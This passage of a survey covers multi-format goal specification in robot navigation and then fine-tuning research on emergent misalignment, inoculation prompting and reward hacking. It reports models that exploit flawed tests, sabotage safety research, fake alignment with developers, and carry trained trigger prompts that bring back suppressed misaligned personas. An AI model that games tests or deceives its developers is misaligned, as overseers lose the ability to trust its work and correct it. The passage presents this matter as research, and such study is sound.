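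They compared three designs. The single network encodes every goal with CLIP and keeps its memory from one goal to the next. The chain consists of three separately trained networks, one per format, and passes no memory between them. Its photograph network uses an encoder pretrained on cross-view completion, which had helped image-goal agents match two views and estimate their relative pose. The map-based system maps the objects it detects and compares each new goal with them.

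The table shows results in new buildings for categories that appeared in training. The photograph figures for the three systems are the ones Huang and colleagues list.

| System | Success with names | Success with photographs | Success overall | SPL overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 25.7% | 11.7% | 16.8% | 9.4 |
| Chain of networks | 25.8% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 12.8 |
| Map-based system | 29.4% | 27.9% | 26.3% | 17.5 |

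With names, which both systems encode with CLIP, the single network did as well as the specialist in the chain, so handling three formats did not visibly reduce its performance. With photographs, which the two systems encode differently, the single network was 30 points behind. Khanna and colleagues found the same weakness when they trained networks on photographs alone with CLIP, so the encoder is a more likely cause than the mixing of formats. CLIP captures what its captions mention, such as "a sofa in a living room", but not the details that distinguish one sofa from another.

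A shared embedding lets an agent trained on photographs follow goals given as names, but it discards much of the detail that makes a photograph more specific than a name. The choice of encoder also determined which format was easier. Photographs were easier than names for the chain but harder for the single network.

With descriptions, the map-based system's success rate was about 5 percentage points higher than the chain's, and the single network again did poorly. However, the map-based system also received the object's category with every photograph and description, which narrowed its search. Its main weakness was recognizing objects. With perfect object labels, its overall success rate rose from 26.3% to 56.7%.

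### Memory and noise

An agent that passed an oven while looking for a chair should be able to go straight back when someone asks for the oven. Khanna and colleagues tested whether agents use memory this way by erasing each system's memory after every goal. The map-based system's SPL (success weighted by path length) fell from 17.6 to 9.4, and its success rate fell from 26.4% to 21.2%. The single network's scores dropped less, from 9.4 to 9.0 in SPL and from 16.8% to 14.9% in success rate.

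The single network's success rate rose during an episode, from 10.6% on the first goal to 20.0% on later ones. Khanna and colleagues take this as a sign that memory matters, but most of the improvement seems to have another cause. The network's average over all goals was 6.2 points above its rate on the first goal, and erasing its memory lowered success by only 1.9 points. Later searches may do better because they start where the previous one ended instead of at a random spot.

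The researchers had hoped the agent's memory would contain a rough map, as the memory of the blind point-goal agents did. Those agents only had to remember what helped them reach one known place, but an agent with changing goals has to remember objects before it knows whether they will become goals.

Khanna and colleagues also tested the systems after adding random noise to the goal photographs, replacing names with synonyms and paraphrasing the descriptions. Of these changes, synonyms hurt the map-based system most, because its object detector did not recognize the less common words. The two systems without a map handled synonyms better because of CLIP, and noise in the photographs barely affected them. Paraphrasing hurt all three systems. On average, the chain lost 25% of its successes and the map-based system lost 53%. These results can't rank the formats by robustness, since there is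 no common scale for comparing noise in a photograph with unusual words.

### Does training on one format help with another?

Huang and colleagues trained one agent to accept a goal given as a point, a photograph or an object name. The agent also receives a floor plan, camera images and depth images. It has a separate encoder for each goal format, and each training example used only one format. The researchers also trained a specialist agent for each format, and a version of the multi-format agent without the floor plan.

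| Goal | Specialist | Trained on all three | Trained on all three, no floor plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 42.1% | 42.0% | 25.8% |
| Photograph | 25.4% | 28.9% | 22.6% |
| Object name | 24.3% | 28.6% | 20.9% |

Joint training raised success with photograph and name goals by about four percentage points each, but did not raise it with point goals. Huang and colleagues conclude that the spatial knowledge learned from point goals carries over to the other formats. The gains could also come from additional training data. Only about 66,000 of the 216,000 training episodes ended at an object that could serve as a photograph or name goal, so the specialists in those formats presumably trained on less than a third of the paths. The point specialist could probably use all of them, which would explain why joint training did not help with point goals. Training the photograph specialist on 216,000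 photograph episodes would distinguish between the two explanations.

The floor plan raised the success rate by 16 points when the goal was given as coordinates, but by only 6 when it was given as a photograph and 8 when it was given as a name. As in the flat with four mugs, a plan helps most when the agent can locate the goal on it.

Researchers now also mix formats on a much larger scale. In *OmniVLA*, Hirose, Glossop and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model on goals given as positions, photographs, sentences and combinations of these. They randomly left out parts of the goal so that the model would learn to use every format, and report that it outperforms specialists in each. Its 9,500 hours of training data came from ten kinds of robot and vehicle. A specialist could not have used all of these recordings, so more data may again explain part of the advantage. Mixing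 formats doesn't always help, since joint training in *DeicticVLA* made a robot arm worse at following sentences. Variety within a format can also matter, as it may have for the sketch policy trained on several kinds of picture.

The model also uses the formats for different tasks. The project page for *OmniVLA* describes position goals 25 to 100 metres away, but photographs of places at most 3 metres away. To reach a more distant place using photographs, the robot follows a stored series of them. A user can also combine a position with a sentence about how to get there. *Less Is More* (2026) adds that the model always predicts eight points along its path, even when the goal is closer than the eighth, and that a separate program stops the robot. Good results in every format therefore don't show that the model pursues all goals in the same way.

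Other systems are designed to share part of the strategy across goal formats. Like *ABot-N1*, *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (2025) expresses every goal as text. The system in *One-Step World Models for Multi-Modal Goal Navigation* (2026) uses a network that isn't given the goal to predict what the camera would see after each of several possible movements. It then scores the predicted pictures by visual similarity if the goal is a photograph, by how well picture and text match if it is a sentence, and with estimated depth if it is a point. The system can therefore use what the network has learned about movement for every format.

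### Seven ways to describe a target

Goals in a single format can also differ in kind. *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) trained one agent on seven types of written goal in simulated houses, and tested it with 15 object categories and with the full set of 863.

| Type of goal | Example | Success, 15 categories | Success, 863 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | A vase | 57.5% | 38.7% |
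| Category and room | A vase in the living room | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| Comparison | The smallest vase in the bedroom | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Use | A container for fresh flowers | 62.4% | 43.5% |
| Nearby objects | A vase near a tennis racket | 45.1% | 44.5% |
| Description | A brown vase with a bird on its side | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| Room only | A bedroom | 74.5% | 67.5% |

With about 200 episodes per type, each figure has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. Naming the room raised success by 15.5 points with the full set of categories but not with the small one. In a related test with perfect object detection, the agent succeeded about 85% of the time on plain categories from either set, so the full set is harder mainly because the agent has trouble recognizing the objects. Naming the room apparently helps most when the agent has trouble matching the object's name alone to anything in view.

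Detailed descriptions had the lowest success rates, although they contain the most information. They also rule out the most objects, which can make them harder to satisfy. Any vase satisfies "a vase", but only one may be brown with a bird on its side. A goal that names a use can be easier because several objects may qualify. The table therefore compares tasks that differ in difficulty as well as wording.

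The agent learned by imitating a program that took the shortest path to each target, yet it looked into rooms and turned back when it found nothing. This seems to conflict with the poor results of the *Habitat-Web* agent that learned from shortest paths. Ehsani and colleagues point to the variety of their houses as an explanation. With 100,000 training episodes, an agent found 57.0% of its targets when trained in 10,000 houses and 43.5% when trained in 100. Switching to an older image encoder based on CLIP had a larger effect, reducing success from 55.0% to 19.6%.

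### Requests that only imply the target

People often state a need instead of naming an object, as in "the room feels stuffy". *IntentionNav* tests agents on 500 such requests, each written in formal, natural, casual and emotional styles. Three general-purpose models (GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) each guided the same navigation system.

On average, the models identified the intended kind of object in 48.3% of episodes. The robot came within 2 metres of it at some point in 68.7% of episodes, but ended there in 24.9%. In at least a fifth of all episodes, the robot came close to the intended kind of object even though the model had not identified it as the target. Being near the target is therefore weak evidence of pursuing it, as with the CoinRun agent that sometimes ran into coins.

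A control experiment replaced the formal requests with the object's name and changed nothing else. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, success rose from 28.0% to 44.8%, while the share of episodes in which the robot came within 2 metres of the target rose only from 70.6% to 77.6%. Omitting the name therefore affected where the robot stopped more than whether it came near the target. The newer models that Zhou and colleagues tested find named objects much more reliably, so they would probably succeed more often in this control too.

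The style of the request made little difference on average, with success ranging from 23.9% for casual requests to 26.7% for formal ones. The kind of hint seemed to matter more. Requests that mentioned an activity succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% for those that described only what the object does or looks like. But this gap may partly reflect the objects themselves, because different hints belonged to different objects, while the four styles were compared on the same object.

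Each model succeeded in all four styles on only 5.6% to 9.6% of the requests. If the four attempts were independent, with a 25% chance each, the figure would be about 0.4%. If wording and chance made no difference, it would be about 25%. Some requests were therefore consistently easier than others, but the outcome for a given object often changed from one wording to the next. Running the same wording four times would show how much of that variation is due to chance rather than wording.

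## Language models trained on the same answers under different instructions

Every model in these experiments receives its goal as text. Researchers vary only what the text asks for, while training the model to give the same or similar answers. This is a smaller change than replacing a sentence with a photograph, but it allows tighter control because the network and the answers can stay the same.

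Most of the experiments use fine-tuning, which trains a finished language model further on example conversations. Like behavioural cloning, it raises the probability that the model gives the recorded answer to the recorded request. The request can include a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's first message.

### Insecure code for a class

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such misaligned answers about 20% of the time.

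The researchers also trained control models. One group learned to answer the same requests with secure code. Another learned the original insecure answers, but the users in its training data asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that neither group became broadly misaligned.

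Betley and colleagues' explanation is that giving flawed code in response to an innocent request suggests an assistant with bad intentions, while giving it to a teacher who asked for it is helpful. The code alone is consistent with either kind of assistant. Reaching the coin and reaching the wall similarly earned the same reward in the CoinRun experiment on goal misgeneralization, but here the request distinguishes the malicious assistant from the helpful one.

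The teaching purpose did not remove all the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they surrounded the same questions with text about preparing materials for a class, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that text. The effect almost disappeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

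Framing can affect a model's answers even without training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put eight pieces of harmful advice into a model's prompt, either as demonstrations or as documents, and then asked it questions. With financial advice, 32.4% of the scored answers were misaligned after demonstrations, compared with 0.7% after documents with identical content.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

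If a stated purpose can limit what a model learns from bad answers, developers might add one deliberately. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published this idea in the same month, in papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The trait then appears less often than it would after ordinary training.

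Tan and colleagues demonstrated the method on a harmless pair of traits. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths questions with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Then they asked it other questions, with a system prompt whose only instruction was to be concise.

| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
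| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

The model in the top row learned both traits. When the training instructions asked for one trait, the model learned mainly the other, although no training answer showed either trait alone. The traits separated less cleanly with a different neutral prompt, and the model in the middle row then used English capitals only 35% of the time.

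They also added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example of insecure code. With this instruction, GPT-4.1 became far less misaligned in general but still wrote insecure code. The models from the teaching experiment also wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original requests. In both cases, the instruction limited how far the training generalized but did not prevent the narrow behaviour.

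Wichers and colleagues used the method to keep a model from relying on a shortcut. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambience had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had 0, 1 or 2, so the model could do fairly well by checking whether a review mentioned ambience. The test data reversed this pattern. Adding the instruction that reviews in the ambience category have higher ratings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Similar instructions about food or shoe size worked much worse.

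The instructions that best brought out the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to protect best against it. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other experiments. Small changes in wording could still matter a lot. For stopping a model from agreeing with wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

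### How a request can suppress what it asks for

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. Suppose a model would answer a maths question in Spanish with a probability of 1%. The Spanish in the training answer then adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits to the loss, which training reduces by changing the model's weights. The instruction "You always respond in Spanish" might raise the probability to 90%, reducing the loss to 0.15 bits before any training. The capital letters are still as surprising as before, so the model mostly learns to write in capitals. When the instruction is removed, the model's default language has hardly changed.

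The instruction is the same in every example, so it provides no information that distinguishes one training answer from another. Its effect comes from what the model already knows. In CoinRun, the constant sentence about the coin did not reliably have such an effect.

Tan and colleagues tested this dependence on earlier knowledge. They first taught a model to speak German when its system prompt was "You are Alice" and Spanish when it was "You are Bob". Then they trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first round of training, the second made it speak German as Bob too. The Alice prompt kept German from spreading to the Bob prompt only when the model already associated Alice with German. But in a similar experiment with capital letters, the name worked less well than a direct instruction.

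Wichers and colleagues put the argument into a formula. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows a trait in context C. M₀ is the model before training and Mₛ the model after training with instruction s. C₀ is a context without the instruction and Cₛ one with it. T* is the level of the trait in the training answers, which the trained model is assumed to reach when it sees the instruction. Then

T(Mₛ, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k · [T* − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

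where k is the share of the change under the instruction that carries over to contexts without it. For example, let the trait run from 0 to 100, with an initial level of 10 and a level of 90 in the training answers. Ordinary training raises it by 80 points. If an instruction already brings the untrained model to 80, training only has to add 10 points under that instruction. With k = 1, the model ends up at 20 without the instruction instead of 90.

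In 32 comparisons with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1. The formula also explains some side effects. When the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity kept the model from learning to be brief, but it still became nearly as playful as it did under ordinary training. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also kept the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic.

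But the formula also allows a less welcome kind of protection, in which k is small and the model learns the trait fully under the instruction but does not show it elsewhere. One of Wichers and colleagues' own results is hard to explain without something like this. They trained the base model Qwen 2 on code that passed a visible test without solving the problem. None of their instructions had made the model write such code before this training, yet all of them reduced the behaviour afterwards.

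### Less learning or a hidden switch

A model can tie whatever it learns to a fixed prompt, even an arbitrary one. Riché and Warncke (2026) examined this effect in seven experimental setups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They argue that the effect can make inoculation prompting look more selective than it is, and that it can suppress wanted traits along with unwanted ones. Rewording the instruction from one training example to the next reduced the problem.

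Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found that adding an arbitrary prompt during training is not enough to protect a model from learning malice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers and scored its malice from 0 to 100. It scored 91.7 when trained without protection and 31.6 when trained with instructions that asked for malice. Neutral instructions and random sentences barely helped, leaving 95% and 97% of the malice in place.

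They also found evidence that the instruction reduces the pressure to learn. The instruction lowered the loss on malicious answers and brought the training signal close to zero along a direction in the network's activity that corresponds to malice. However, the protection remained when they removed this part of the signal, so the weaker signal can't fully explain it.

Another of their results suggests that fixed wording contributes to the protection. They trained models on sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily. The models' sycophancy score was 94.1 without protection, 5.6 on average with a single fixed instruction, and 41.1 when each training example used one of three instructions at random. All three instructions asked for the trait, so varying them should have made little difference if all that mattered was how expected the trait was. A model can more easily learn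 to show the trait only when instructed if the instruction is always the same sentence. Grant and colleagues also saw most of the remaining malice disappear when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training.

To look for prompts that switch a trained behavior on, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him. When a test prompt included a formatting request that had accompanied those 90 answers, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, a technique called inoculation, nearly always eliminated this when the test had no system prompt. But when the researchers included the instruction in the test, almost 100% of the answers named Hitler, far more than without inoculation.

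The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates, even though it means the model should not adopt one. Similarly, the robot arms that went to a named object's old place had responded to familiar words without following the instruction. The persona results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different inoculation instruction, only prompts very similar to it triggered the trained behavior.

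Even a harmless system prompt such as "You are a direct, honest assistant" made inoculated models trained on insecure code give misaligned answers. The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models, a prompt brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when it produced an internal state similar to the one the model had been in during training. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The evidence is correlational, so the internal state may not be the cause.

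### Permission to exploit a flawed test

In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from answers it writes itself. If an automatic test determines the reward, the model may learn to exploit flaws in the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, which is a kind of specification gaming.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied the side effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025). They trained models on coding tasks from the company's own training programme, with tests that the models could exploit. Models that learned to exploit the tests also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. The researchers then repeated the training with a system prompt that presented the exploits as acceptable. The models still exploited the tests and received the reward, but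 according to Dubiński and colleagues, this broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

Although the reward and the rewarded behaviour were the same, the wording of the instructions changed what else the model learned. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate cheating with bad character from the text they first train on. Permission interrupts that association, because an assistant doing what it is allowed to do is not cheating. Anthropic has since begun using the method in training its Claude models.

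Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and trained five models per condition. All the models received hints about the flaws, and some were also told that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Misalignment rose as models without this permission learned to exploit the tests, but in models with the permission it stayed close to the level of models that had never learned to exploit them.

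Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission another way. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view and defended it when challenged. Yet after learning to exploit the tests, these models were more misaligned than models that had received no permission, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Some of the difference predated the reinforcement learning, because the documents had already raised the score on one of the misalignment tests.

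The documents may have made the concept of reward hacking more prominent without breaking its association with misconduct. When Jose and Stastny instead used documents to create a new association between reward hacking and a particular style of moral reasoning, later training did spread that style. A model's statements about a behaviour therefore don't reliably predict what it will learn from being rewarded for that behaviour.

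Another replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), was done at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The prompt that asked for exploits produced the highest average misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But Golechha and colleagues caution that most of the rates were low and the margins of error wide. If training causes little misalignment, changing the instruction can't reduce it by much.

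Studies that measured exploits also disagree. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models exploited a flaw almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still did so in 23% to 45% of attempts, depending on the system prompt, compared with up to 49.8% for models that were not inoculated. The *Countdown-Code* result is not entirely reassuring, because it would look the same if the instruction had become a trigger for the exploit.

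### Why reinforcement learning may be safer

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the permissive system prompt, so their result alone does not rule out a switch. Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, but they approximated two of its features in fine-tuning.

The first was that the model learns from its own answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. The instruction later triggered misalignment in 11.6% of answers to general questions when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and in 21.6% when another model had written them. Training on its own answers also eliminated the misalignment under prompts that only resembled the instruction. One reason could be that a model's own answers are already fairly probable under the instruction that produced them, so there is less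 to learn from them. However, training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

The other feature was reasoning written out before each answer. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training instruction was 18.4% without reasoning and 3.1% with it. The reasoning can include an innocent explanation, such as that the user wants a wrong answer, and so extend the inoculation. But deleting the reasoning and keeping only the empty markers around it still lowered misalignment from 18.4% to 6.3%, so much of the improvement must come from something else.

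When Anthropic's researchers inserted the permission into finished recordings and fine-tuned a model on them, the model still became misaligned, especially in tests where it acted as an agent. The permission seems to protect better against misalignment when it is present while the model produces the behaviour than when someone adds it afterwards.

### Stronger obedience and attempts at repair

A model trained on bad answers to prompts that request them could also learn to comply with such requests. Wichers and colleagues found this in two of the six models they tested. After inoculation, Qwen 2.5 exploited tests more often when told to and complied with more of the harmful requests in a standard safety test. The restaurant-review model relied more on the ambience shortcut when asked to use it. The other four models showed no increase, and one of them became less abusive when asked to be mean.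 Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful requests.

Inoculation also can't teach a skill that the training answers don't show. A model that stops agreeing with a wrong solution still has to find the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely made genuine corrections on a maths test redesigned to rule out shortcuts.

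Several papers from 2026 describe attempts to make the unwanted trait harder to trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) omits the inoculation instruction from some of the training data, which instead pairs other prompts with clean answers, much as the CoinRun researchers added levels with moved coins. This narrows the range of prompts that bring the trait back and preserves more of the wanted traits. The method depends on sorting the answers correctly, because unwanted answers among the clean ones made the trait leak more at every error rate tested.

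*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small removable addition to the network. In the paper's tests, instructions often failed to bring out the unwanted trait, possibly because the model refused. Asking the model to play a villain worked better.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a learned label with no equivalent in ordinary text, so users can't type it by accident. None of 1,040 typed system prompts put the model into the same internal state as the label. On programming tasks, the method removed the switch in two of three models. It failed for sycophancy, where the models agreed with wrong answers more often than models trained with a competing method. A model may also respond to the label but ignore the rest of the sentence. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained a model on such a label at an earlier stage, and prompts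 that negated the inoculation instruction often still brought out the misaligned behaviour.
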